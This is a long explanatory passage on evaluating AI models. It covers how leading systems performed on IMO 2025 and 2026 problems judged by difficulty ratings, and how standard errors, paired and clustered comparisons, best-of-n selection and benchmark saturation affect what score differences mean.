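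The scale goes up in steps of five. A problem rated 5 is among the easiest acceptable at the IMO. Even members of the best teams might have trouble with a problem rated 25. A problem rated 40 is too hard to be problem 2 or 5, only a handful of contestants solve one rated 45, and Chen calls a 50 "brutal". The ratings are for a well-trained student, and they reflect fiddly details as well as clever ideas, since a contestant can lose points on either.

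| 2025 problem | Subject | MOHS rating | What the leading AI systems did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved it, with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved it by long calculation |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved it in the usual human way |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved it in the usual human way |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved it in the usual human way |
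| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Didn't find the right answer |

No problem on the 2025 paper had a rating between 30 and 45. Chen's ratings for 2000 to 2024 put 59 problems in that range, more than two a year on average, and 2001 was the only year without any. The 2025 results therefore placed the AI systems somewhere between "medium" and "brutal", but couldn't show where.

The lower end of that range wasn't new either. Google announced in May 2025 that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 on the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. The models that scored 35 in 2025 beat AlphaProof's total without solving anything as hard as the hardest problem it had solved, because the 2025 exam had no problem of similar difficulty. Harmonic, a company whose system writes formal proofs as AlphaProof did, solved the same five problems and also failed on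 the sixth.

Problem 3 is a good example of what the models could do. A function f that turns positive integers into positive integers is called "bonza" if f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a) for all positive integers a and b. The task is to find the smallest constant c such that f(n) is at most cn for every bonza function f and every positive integer n.

The obvious first step is to set b = a, which shows that f(a) divides aᵃ − f(a)^f(a). Since f(a) also divides f(a)^f(a), it divides aᵃ. Trying primes next shows that either f(n) = n for every n, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p. In the second case, if some odd prime r divides f(n), then setting a = n and b = r shows that f(n) divides rⁿ − 1, because f(r) = 1. So r divides both rⁿ and rⁿ − 1, and therefore divides 1, which is impossible. No odd prime divides f(n), so f(n) is a power of 2. A few more steps show that f(n) is at most 4n, and there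 is an example where f(n) = 4n for some n, so c = 4.

Each step is natural to try and yields something useful. OpenAI's model took this approach. Chen solved the problem on paper in about an hour and concluded that it was much easier than the team leaders had expected.

The task in Problem 6 is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2,025 by 2,025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. The obvious guess is 4,048. Far fewer tiles are enough, but finding the minimum is hard, and a contestant must also prove that no smaller number works. Nearly everyone failed to solve Problem 6, so Epoch AI would have learned more from a somewhat easier problem of the same kind that still required some originality.

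This argument depends on one coach's difficulty ratings, which Chen warns are subjective. Chen had already complained in *MOHS was a mistake* (vEnhance, 2024) about how students argue over difficulty. But the contestants' results support the ratings in this case. According to vEnhance, 45 contestants tied on 35 points, and everyone ranked from 9th to 90th had essentially solved five problems. The human scores alone show the same large gap in difficulty between problem 6 and the rest.

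A more serious difficulty is that a scale based on what people find hard may not suit machines. Problem 1 was the easiest on the paper for people. It asks about covering a triangular pattern of points with lines, and a person can see that removing a line along one side leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. Chen's solution explains this in one sentence. Google's and OpenAI's models took paragraphs of algebra, and no publicly available model in an independent test solved the problem at all. Problem 3, rated 25, was the only one that any public model solved consistently. In 2024, AlphaProof solved a problem rated 40 but failed on the snail problem, rated 35. A system that solves every problem rated up to 25 will not necessarily solve half of those rated between 30 and 45. It might do well on algebra and badly on anything that requires spatial imagination.

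### The case for reliability

Epoch AI gives the best argument that the 2025 medals were meaningful. Earlier models could sometimes solve problems this difficult, but in 2025 each company submitted only one solution per problem, and all five solutions were complete, with no logical gaps.

Solving five problems in a row requires a high success rate on each. In a separate analysis of contest problems at different levels, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 got 69% on the hardest problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest that selects students for the USAMO. It solved every one of those problems at least once in four tries, so it could solve them all, but not consistently. A model that solves each problem with probability 0.69 will solve five in a row only about 16% of the time (0.69⁵ ≈ 0.16). To have an even chance of solving all five, it needs a success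 rate of about 87% on each.

This kind of reliability is useful outside mathematics, because if an assistant produces a correct proof only one time in three, its user has to work out which proof is correct. It also matters that the models wrote their proofs in ordinary prose. A program can check a number or a piece of code, but no program at the time could fully check such a proof. The models had to meet a standard that experts recognise but find hard to write down.

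Still, five problems are a very small sample from which to estimate reliability, and only two companies had the same result. Stronger evidence came a year later, when Anthropic had Claude Opus 5 write four separate solutions to each of the six 2026 problems and its markers accepted all 24. A model with an 87% chance of success on each attempt would get all 24 right only about 3.5% of the time if the attempts were independent. Repeated attempts at one problem aren't fully independent, since a model that has found the right idea once will probably find it again. But 24 correct proofs are difficult to explain without a higher success rate than the 2025 results could establish.

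### Right answers and complete proofs

If a contest asked only for the value of c in problem 3, anyone who wrote "4" would get full marks, even if they had guessed it from a few examples. The AIME works this way. Its answers are numbers, so a computer can mark them. Its problems also take less time to solve, about 10 minutes for a top human compared with 100 minutes for an IMO problem, according to OpenAI's 2025 announcement.

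The MathArena project tests models on new contests soon after they take place, including some that ask for numerical answers and some that ask for proofs. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) explains that each model answers every problem four times, and its score is the average. A program reads the numerical answers. For proofs, expert graders first write a marking scheme, because the IMO doesn't publish its own. Two judges then mark each solution independently, without knowing which model wrote it.

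The models did far better at giving answers than at writing proofs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.5% on the 2025 AIME, above the 84.4% that marked the top 1% of human participants. On the 2025 IMO it scored 31%, or about 13 points out of 42. That was the highest score among the models MathArena tested in July, and *AI for Mathematics* (Gadgil, 2025) quotes MathArena's verdict on those models, "Not Even Bronze". Balunovic and colleagues later tested newer models, including GPT-5, which had scored 95% on the AIME. The best of these still scored slightly less than 40% on the IMO problems.

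IMO problems are much harder than AIME problems, which alone would lower the scores, so the difference can't be read as the share of right answers for which models have no real argument. The marks on individual problems help separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of requiring a proof. On problems 4 and 5, both rated 15, Gemini 2.5 Pro got substantial partial credit but lost points for fairly minor logical flaws, so requiring a complete proof did lower its scores. No model found the right answer to problem 6, so they would also have failed a version that asked only for a numerical answer.

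The USAMO, which has six proof problems like the IMO, shows a similar pattern over a longer period. In March 2025, the MathArena team marked models' proofs from that year's contest for a study called *Proof or Bluff?* Epoch AI recalls that no model did well at first. Shortly before the July IMO, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* put the best general-purpose models at two problems out of six. On one problem in the hardest category, the highest mark MathArena's judges gave was half a point out of seven, for a start in roughly the right direction. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the 2026 USAMO, according to Intelligibberish's *GPT-5.4 Scores 95% on USAMO 2026*. Models had reached that level on the AIME in 2025, so proofs lagged behind numerical answers by about a year.

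Testing on a new IMO paper also carries little risk of contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the problems in training. Balunovic and colleagues found strong signs that leading models had seen the 2024 AIME problems this way. By contrast, Claude Opus 5's training data ended in May 2026, two months before that year's IMO, and the model had no internet access during the test.

### One submission from many attempts

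Gemini 2.5 Pro had a great deal of help in reaching its 31% score on the IMO. For each of the four solutions it submitted per problem, the model wrote 32 candidates and compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament until one was left. Across six problems, it wrote 768 candidate proofs, of which the human judges saw 24. The MathArena team said that the tournament raised scores significantly.

Suppose a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts. The chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%, so the model could submit a correct proof about 81% of the time if it always recognised one. But the model has to choose the proof itself, and if only one of the 32 is correct, that proof must win five rounds to be submitted. A model that prefers the correct proof 80% of the time will pick it in all five rounds about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Selection can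 therefore raise a score a lot, but how much depends on how well the model judges proofs.

The same model can get very different totals depending on how it is run. Epoch AI mentions a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who reported getting a gold-medal performance from Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. The professor wrote a program that called the model repeatedly, without training it further. On MathArena, the same model scored about 13 points. A headline that gives "Gemini's IMO score" leaves out the program, which may be the most important part of the system.

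Google's own results showed a similar gap. Its public Deep Think model was a variation of the model that won gold, and by the company's account it scored 61% on the 2025 IMO problems, against 83% for the version that took part. Epoch AI gave the public version two hard problems from 2024, the snail problem and the one rated 40 that AlphaProof had solved. It failed on both in all ten attempts. People who read about the gold medal in July and then tried the released product were using a noticeably weaker model.

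A model that chooses among its own attempts is doing what a student does when trying several approaches and handing in the best one, but on a larger scale, since no student can write 32 full solutions in 90 minutes. The mathematician Terence Tao, a former IMO gold medallist, made the general point that what AI can do depends on how it is tested. Many hidden attempts are fine for someone who only wants a correct proof, as long as they are affordable. But they make comparing the model with a student, or with last year's model, nearly meaningless unless the tester reports how many there were.

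Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5 is easier to interpret in this respect because the model worked without tools or any surrounding program. All four of its attempts at each problem counted, not just the best. The one exception was that when an attempt reached its limit of 256,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), Anthropic tried again with the model set to think less. This happened for one solution.

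### Human and automatic marking

Most benchmarks avoid proofs because expert marking is slow and expensive. The marking also has to be consistent for scores to be comparable. Before the 2025 contest, Myers and Buzzard (2025) discussed online how to mark AI proofs. Joseph Myers, who had marked Google's a year earlier, assumed that a proper comparison with students required the same marking schemes, which aren't public. Companies that wanted such a comparison should have asked the organisers for coordinators who had just marked the students' solutions to the same problems.

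By this standard, Google's 35 points in 2025 are more reliable than OpenAI's. The former medallists who marked OpenAI's proofs surely know what a complete solution looks like, but they didn't have the official marking schemes and hadn't marked hundreds of scripts that week. This probably made little difference, because the five proofs were complete and a marking scheme matters most when markers must decide how many points to deduct for a gap. For a score like MathArena's 31%, which includes a lot of partial credit, the choice of scheme could change the total by several points.

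Unusual proofs are harder to mark even when they are correct. Coordinators can quickly assess a clean solution that follows the expected route, but they must check a messy one line by line. OpenAI's proofs in 2025 were oddly terse, like notes. Dolinar said that the IMO's graders found most of Google's proofs easy to follow.

AI models have since taken over much of the marking. In 2025 Balunovic and colleagues still considered automatic marking insufficient for proofs. For the 2026 USAMO, MathArena used three models as judges, after rewriting the solutions so that a judge couldn't recognise a model by its style. If the judges' marks were within two points of each other, the lowest counted, and otherwise a person decided. GPT-5.4 was both a judge and a contestant, so taking the lowest mark was a sensible precaution against favouritism. When people checked the results, they changed the marks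 of only three solutions, by at most two points each.

Anthropic used a similar panel for Claude Opus 5. A model wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and staff compared the schemes with published solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two older Claude models then judged every proof, and a proof counted as correct only if all three accepted it. This rule is strict, but two of the three judges were Anthropic's own models, and all three used the same marking scheme. If one judge missed a mistake, the others might well miss it too.

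Anthropic therefore also asked human experts to mark one solution per problem. It had specified in advance that they would get the first of the four attempts at each problem, so nobody could pick the best-looking proof. The experts gave all six solutions full marks. Those marks are enough to support the score of 42, but the claim that all 24 attempts succeeded depends on the AI judges for the other 18.

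The 2026 paper also had several problems of a kind missing in 2025, those that very good students usually fail. All six members of the British team solved problems 1 and 4, and five solved problem 5, but only two solved problem 2 and only one solved problems 3 and 6, even though the team came equal 8th of 117 countries. The American team came second, but only two of its six members got full marks on problem 3, while three others got four points for partial progress, according to the official IMO results. An AI system that scored 42 had to solve all of these problems, but the score can't show how much harder a problem it could have solved, because 42 is the maximum.

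## When is a small difference between two scores real?

Suppose a company announces that its new model scores 89% on MMLU, one percentage point more than the old model. The gain may come from greater knowledge, but it may also come from luck with the questions, a better prompt, more attempts, or the company running the test several times and publishing the best result. Statistics can measure the luck with the questions quite well. A reader can rule out the other explanations only by finding out how the company ran the test.

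### The standard error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a huge pool of similar questions. The students who collected MMLU's questions could have copied them from different practice exams, and a model would then have scored slightly higher or lower without being any better or worse. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. When every answer is either right or wrong, it is

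SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the model's score as a fraction and n is the number of questions.

For a model that scores 88% on MMLU, p(1 − p) is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.106. Dividing by 14,000 questions and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0027, or 0.27 percentage points. Because of the square root, a test needs four times as many questions to halve its standard error.

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below a model's score to 1.96 standard errors above it. If testers drew many new samples of questions and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the score the model would get on the whole pool of questions.

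| Test | Questions | Score | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | about 14,000 | 88% | 0.27 points | 88% ± 0.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 198 | 87% | 2.4 points | 87% ± 4.7 |
| AIME (contest mathematics) | 30 | 90% | 5.5 points | 90% ± 10.7 |

The AIME interval runs up to 100.7%, but a score can't exceed 100%. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve, and 30 results are too few when the score is near 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that this method works for benchmarks with thousands of questions but usually understates the uncertainty badly on those with fewer than a few hundred.

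The formula works worst for perfect scores. If a model solves all 30 AIME problems, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a model with a 90.5% chance of solving each problem would get all 30 right about one time in twenty. The formula is also useless for an IMO, which has only six problems.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, an unusually easy set raises both scores, so much of the luck cancels out in the difference between them. Statisticians take advantage of this with a paired comparison, which compares the models' answers question by question.

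Suppose models A and B answer 14,000 questions, and on 94% of them they are both right or both wrong. Only A is right on 3.5% (490 questions), and only B is right on 2.5% (350 questions), so A leads by 1.0 point. If the models were equally good, each of the 840 questions that only one model got right would be like a coin toss. A would get about 420 of them, with a standard deviation of about 14.5. A got 490, which is hard to explain by chance.

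The standard error of the paired difference is √((0.035 + 0.025 − 0.01²)/14,000), or about 0.21 points. Someone who had only the two total scores would have to treat them as independent and take the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which gives about 0.40 points for scores near 88%. A lead of 1.0 point is convincing by either calculation. With the same amount of disagreement, a lead of half a point would be more than twice the paired standard error but only 1.25 times the unpaired one, so only the paired comparison could show that it was real.

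Announcements normally give only the total scores, but a reader can still estimate whether a difference is real. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the paired standard error of the difference was about the same as the ordinary standard error of one model's score. The "±" figures in the table above are therefore also roughly the gains needed to make luck with the questions an unlikely explanation: half a point on MMLU, almost 5 points on GPQA Diamond and around 11 on a 30-question AIME set.

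In OpenAI's September 2026 table, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95.3% on GPQA Diamond and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 93.7%, a difference of about three questions. By Wang's rule, a gap between scores this high should be about 3 points before it counts as real, so a gap of 1.6 points is no reason to think that Gemini knows more science.

### What repeated runs can fix

Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Wang separates this variation from the variation that comes from which questions are on the test. Averaging the results of many runs reduces only the first kind.

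Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond 16 times on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and got an average of 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. The standard error formula gives 3.5 points for a single run at that score. The 15 extra runs reduced the standard error only slightly because all 16 runs used the same 198 questions.

Averaging helps much more in a paired comparison, where most of the variation from the choice of questions has already cancelled out. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, a difference between two total scores must reach 11 points to pass the usual 95% test. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and adding averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. In another of Wang's examples, two versions of a model in training looked indistinguishable on 500 programming tasks when their scores were treated as independent.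 The paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive, and averaging over five successive saved versions of each raised it to 3.5.

Still, a small test can't reliably detect small gains. Miller estimates that a benchmark needs about 1,000 questions to detect a true difference of three points four times out of five. This estimate contains an arithmetic error, and Miller's stated assumptions give about 730, but GPQA Diamond has far fewer questions than either figure.

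### Questions that come in groups

The standard error formula assumes that each question is drawn independently from the pool. Many reading tests break this assumption because they include several questions about the same passage. A model that misunderstands the passage is likely to get several of them wrong, so ten questions about one passage measure its ability less precisely than ten questions about ten different passages.

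Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which treats each passage as the unit that the testers drew at random. It starts from the ordinary standard error and adds a term for how strongly results within a group go together. If they don't go together at all, nothing changes. Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three tests:

| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
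|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

DROP's standard error roughly triples when the calculation accounts for related questions, so its 9,622 questions are about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. MGSM contains 250 problems, each in ten languages. If a model always solved a problem in every language or in none, the test would amount to 250 questions and the standard error would grow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. It actually grows by a factor of 1.9, because models sometimes solve a problem in one language and fail it in another. The same correction applies to translated versions of MMLU, where a large question count can come from repeating the same questions in many languages.

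Accounting for grouped questions can reverse the conclusion from a table of results. Miller compares two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, on three tests. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, a set of 5,000 mathematics problems, while Dreadnought leads by more on the other two, with 3.1 points on HumanEval and 2.7 on MGSM. But with paired and clustered standard errors, the 95% interval for Galleon's lead runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points, while the intervals for both of Dreadnought's leads include zero, so only Galleon's lead is hard to explain by chance.

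### Gemini Ultra against GPT-4

In December 2023 Google announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU, compared with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. On a test with 14,000 questions, a lead of 3.6 points is far too large to be due to chance. But the models were tested differently. GPT-4 was given five solved examples in its prompt, while Gemini Ultra generated 32 chains of thought for each question.

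If enough of Gemini Ultra's chains of reasoning agreed on an answer, that answer counted. Otherwise, the model gave its most probable answer without any written working. Google set the required level of agreement by trying the method on a separate set of questions.

Google's *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the model, also has the figures for a fair comparison:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
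|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Most probable answer, no written working | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| 32 chains of thought, with the agreement rule | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 leads Gemini Ultra by 2.7 points when the prompt includes five solved examples, and trails it by 2.7 points with the more elaborate method. Each gap is more than six standard errors, even if one treats the scores as independent. Chance explains neither gap, so which model scored higher on MMLU depended on the prompting method.

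Each method can be defended. Five examples and one answer is closer to how people used chatbots at the time, and 32 chains of thought take far more computing. But a developer who cares about accuracy can pay for the extra computing, and Google tested GPT-4 the same way through OpenAI's paid service. Google had, however, tried several methods and put the one that suited its own model best in the headline. Writing 32 chains of thought without the agreement rule raised Gemini Ultra only to 85.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from the rule for when to trust the chains, and few users would have had that rule.

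The evidence that Gemini Ultra outscored human experts was much weaker than the evidence that it outscored GPT-4. Google reports a score of 90.04%, 0.24 points above the experts' estimated 89.8%. That gap is smaller than the standard error of Gemini's score, 0.25 points, so even if the estimate for experts had been exact, the test couldn't have shown that the model was above it.

### Other differences in method

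Two testers can give the same model the same questions and get scores that differ by more than most announced gains. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, but the same version averaged 55% over Epoch AI's 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different settings but couldn't identify which ones, because testers often don't publish their prompts or their temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words). In a later analysis reported by The Decoder, Epoch AI found that scores varied most with the company running the model. Many companies rent out access to the same open model, and their versions can score very differently.

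Formatting alone can lower a model's score by many points. Epoch AI's software gave no credit on GPQA Diamond unless the answer followed a set format, and three small models scored between 13% and 15%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025, Artificial Analysis at first rejected answers that began "The best answer is". According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, the models' scores rose once Artificial Analysis accepted those answers.

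Refusals can change a score even more. When Claude Fable 5 refused a question on GPQA Diamond, Vals AI passed it to an older model, and the two models together scored 93.18%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the score fell to 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong answers. Which figure is more useful to someone depends on whether they have set up the same backup model, but neither is a good measure of how much science Fable 5 knows.

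The number of attempts has a similar effect. Under a rule called pass@8, a model gets credit if any of eight attempts is right. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3 Deep Think uses pass@8 for every model on one physics benchmark, which keeps the comparison fair. Comparing scores based on different numbers of attempts can mislead readers. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* describes a test of AI research skills on which Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15, then about 0.72 after recalculating the result to allow several attempts.

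Ordinary standard errors leave all of this out, so they are often too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate by Messing that the standard errors from typical testing software are 40% to 60% too small. By that estimate, MMLU's standard error of 0.27 points should be between 0.45 and 0.7.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used an even more cautious test in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They checked whether the top five models on each of 60 benchmarks differed by more than the uncertainty in their scores, and found nearly half of the benchmarks saturated. To calculate that uncertainty, they replaced the number of questions with its square root, so that a few huge tests wouldn't look extremely precise. MMLU's 14,000 questions then count as about 118, and two models near 88% must differ by more than 8 points to count as different.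 That is far too strict if both models took the test under the same conditions. It is more reasonable for scores from different companies, whose prompts may differ, since a change of prompt typically moved MMLU scores by four or five points in 2024.

### Picking the best result

A company that runs a test many times and publishes the highest score will overstate its model's ability, even if it conducts every run honestly. If repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five will be about 1.2 points above the model's average, and the best of twenty about 1.9. If the company then compares its best of twenty with a single run of a rival's model, it will appear to lead by almost two points on average, even if the two models are equally good.

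Developers can also choose which training run to publish, since training the same model twice from different random starting points gives slightly different models. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) examined the descriptions of 198 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Test scores appeared in 144 of the descriptions, but only three gave results from more than one training run. None said how often training had failed. Someone who follows the published recipe may therefore be comparing an ordinary run with the developer's best.

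In 2025, Meta entered a special version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in the public ranking on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. Meta had tuned this version to please voters, and it tended to write long answers with plenty of emoticons. According to The Decoder, LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model. The ranking may well have measured that version's popularity accurately, but it gave little information about the standard version.

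Choosing which benchmarks to talk about has the same effect. If two equally good models take 40 tests, about two will show a difference that passes the 95% standard by chance, and an announcement can lead with those two.

### How often do reports give the uncertainty?

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 that introduced benchmarks for language models. It found that 16.0% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

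Companies' reports on their own models vary in what they include. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared how three companies presented results from the same virology test. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave labelled confidence intervals but left out human experts' scores. The reports on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 included the experts' scores but not labelled confidence intervals.

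Google's *Model Evaluation* for Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) reports averages of several runs on smaller benchmarks to reduce variation. It gives no intervals, and its scores for rival models come from their developers, public leaderboards and Google's own tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes 95% intervals on some charts, but usually gives the scores in the text without them.

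In one of the card's results, on 49 research-level mathematics problems, Anthropic measured Claude Mythos 5.1 at 91.33% over four runs and took a score of 86.73% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from MathArena's public ranking. With four attempts per problem, the lead is nine attempts out of 196. Those attempts aren't independent, because each problem is attempted four times, just as several reading questions share a passage. The standard error for 49 problems at 91% is about 4 points, or somewhat less after averaging the four runs. The 4.6-point lead might be real, but a reader would need the results for each problem to tell.

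Error bars can mislead too. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Ian Arawjo, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, points out that AI companies mostly draw bars that extend one standard error either side of the score, often without labelling them. Such a bar covers the true value only about 68% of the time, though people tend to read it as almost certain to do so. If the scores are independent and two of these bars just touch, equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If two 95% bars just touch, the chance is only about 0.6%. A reader therefore can't use the bars to judge the gap between two scores without knowing which kind the chart shows.

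Reporting uncertainty properly takes little extra space. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a programming benchmark from November, ran nearly every model five times on each of 100 tasks. It gives one uncertainty interval for the choice of tasks and another for the variation between runs. It also compares the models task by task and adjusts for the number of comparisons, so a chance difference is less likely to pass as a real one. It reports the average of each model's best run out of five separately, so readers can tell whether the main score is an average or a maximum.

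## How much progress does a rise in a score represent?

Suppose a model's score rises by four percentage points on a test large enough to rule out luck with the questions. The rise looks the same on a chart whether the model started at 50% or 95%, but other ways of expressing it make the two rises very different in size.

| Rise in score | Right answers | Wrong answers | Odds of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
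| 50% to 54% | 8% more | 8% fewer | multiplied by 1.2 |
| 86% to 90% | 4.7% more | 29% fewer | multiplied by 1.5 |
| 95% to 99% | 4.2% more | 80% fewer | multiplied by 5.2 |

The odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. At 86% the odds are 86 to 14, or about 6.1, and at 90% they are 90 to 10, or 9. The rise from 50% to 54% is the largest of the three if we compare right answers, and the smallest if we compare errors or odds.

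The size of the gain depends on what someone wants from the model, so none of these is its true size. A person who checks every answer gets four more usable answers per hundred in all three cases. But if mistakes are independent, the chance of getting ten right answers in a row goes from 0.1% to 0.2% with the first rise, from 22% to 35% with the second, and from 60% to 90% with the third. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) contrasts an autopilot, which is useless until it is almost always right, with a system that makes scientific breakthroughs, which would be hugely valuable even if it rarely succeeded.

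On MMLU, a rise from 95% to 99% is also hard to interpret because about 6.5% of the questions have label errors. A model that answered every sound question correctly would still have to match the official answer on about 85% of the faulty ones to reach 99%. Some of those are just unclear, and a good model might infer the intended answer. But a model that reproduces most of the mistakes in an answer key was probably trained on that key, so part of the apparent 80% cut in errors could be memorisation.

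Label errors also distort the rise from 86% to 90%, which is close to the gap between the headline scores of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. If a model gets every faulty question wrong, this rise cuts its avoidable mistakes from 7.5 to 3.5 per hundred questions, a 53% reduction, compared with 29% for all mistakes.

IMO points are uneven too, because the easiest and the hardest problem are both worth seven.

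### Why scores give an order but not a size

Claims that one model was a bigger advance than another, or that progress is slowing down, require a scale on which each unit always represents the same amount of improvement. Temperature has such a scale, since a rise from 10°C to 11°C is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20°C to 21°C. Lewis argues that AI capability has no such scale. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but nobody would conclude that they are 50% better.

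The size of a gain depends partly on which questions the test happens to include. If 60 questions on a 100-question test require reading a circuit diagram, a model that learns this skill could gain 60 points. A successor that learns five harder skills, each needed for two questions, would gain only ten. A chart of the scores would show a large gain followed by a small one, although the successor learned more.

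Some measures have natural units. Someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. Chess Elo ratings are calculated so that a 100-point lead means about a 64% chance of winning, for beginners and grandmasters alike. This works because being good at chess is nearly the same as beating other players, which isn't true of most work. For example, a model that beats another model in 99.9% of programming contests isn't a thousand times better at programming.

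Lewis considers money the least bad measure, because what customers will pay for a better model at least shows what the improvement is worth to them. Researchers can also measure how much faster people finish a task with AI help. Even an ordinary benchmark can measure progress in time, by showing how many months one model trailed another in reaching the same score. The lag of about a year between AIME answers and USAMO proofs is one such comparison.

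### How many benchmarks are saturated?

Akhtar and colleagues, who studied 60 benchmarks, distinguish saturated benchmarks from stagnated ones. On a stagnated benchmark, the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable but well below the maximum. For example, a hard test on which the top five models all score around 20% is stagnated, and a new kind of model may well score clearly higher than the others.

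Their saturation index starts from the gap between the best and fifth-best models. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives a number R, and the index is

S = e^(−R²).

The index is 1 if the five models tie, and it approaches 0 as the gap grows beyond what chance could explain. On a test with 14,000 questions, scores of 92% for the best model and 90% for the fifth-best give an R of about 0.54 and an index of 0.75. If the fifth-best model scored 84% instead, the index would be about 0.03. Akhtar and colleagues count an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level, including 14 at 0.9 or more.

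The exact share deserves little weight, because it depends on Akhtar and colleagues' decision to replace the number of questions with its square root. If all 14,000 questions were counted, the gap between 92% and 90% would be almost six standard errors, and the index would be close to zero. When they tried the full counts, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. But the order from least to most saturated barely changed, so the study is better evidence about which benchmarks saturate sooner than about how many are saturated. The formula also ignores how high the scores are, so some of the 29 benchmarks may have stagnated rather than saturated.

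Akhtar and colleagues also looked at which design features might keep a benchmark useful for longer:

- **Age:** 54.5% of benchmarks more than five years old were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released in the past two years. The difference is small enough to be chance.
- **Size:** Tests with more questions were less saturated. This is partly built into the index, because a larger test has a smaller standard error.
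- **Authors:** Benchmarks that experts had put together held up better than others of similar age.
- **Secrecy:** Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the benchmarks did so, too few to show a modest benefit.
- **Format:** Tests with open-ended answers were about as saturated as those with fixed options. Tests that generate questions from a template were no worse than the rest.
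- **Language:** Multilingual benchmarks seemed to last longer, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

If a test measures a skill well and the leading models all score near the top, they may have mastered that skill, so saturation isn't necessarily a failure.

### Why a flat line is not a halt

Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% on MMLU in December 2023, which left later models at most ten points to gain, and label errors made several of those points nearly meaningless. MMLU scores therefore had to level off regardless of how AI progressed. Between 2024 and 2026, the best AI score at the IMO rose from 28 to 42 points.

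In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) explain the flattening with a simple model. A question helps to separate AI models only if its difficulty is close to their level, since they will all get a much easier question right and a much harder one wrong. As the models improve, fewer of a fixed test's questions distinguish between them. New questions that do so become more expensive to write, because few experts can write a question that the best models get wrong and still be sure of the answer.

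Models that score about the same on a saturated test can score very differently on another. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) called the graduate-level science test GPQA clearly saturated. But Anthropic's Claude Mythos had just scored 80% on a test of handling very long inputs, where no earlier model had reached 40%. Epoch AI's staff also laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step in the instructions first used each part. The best models got about 40% right.

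A flat line near the maximum doesn't show whether models are still improving. But a line that stayed flat at 40% for two years, on a test without serious errors, would be a real sign that models had stopped improving at the skill being tested.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

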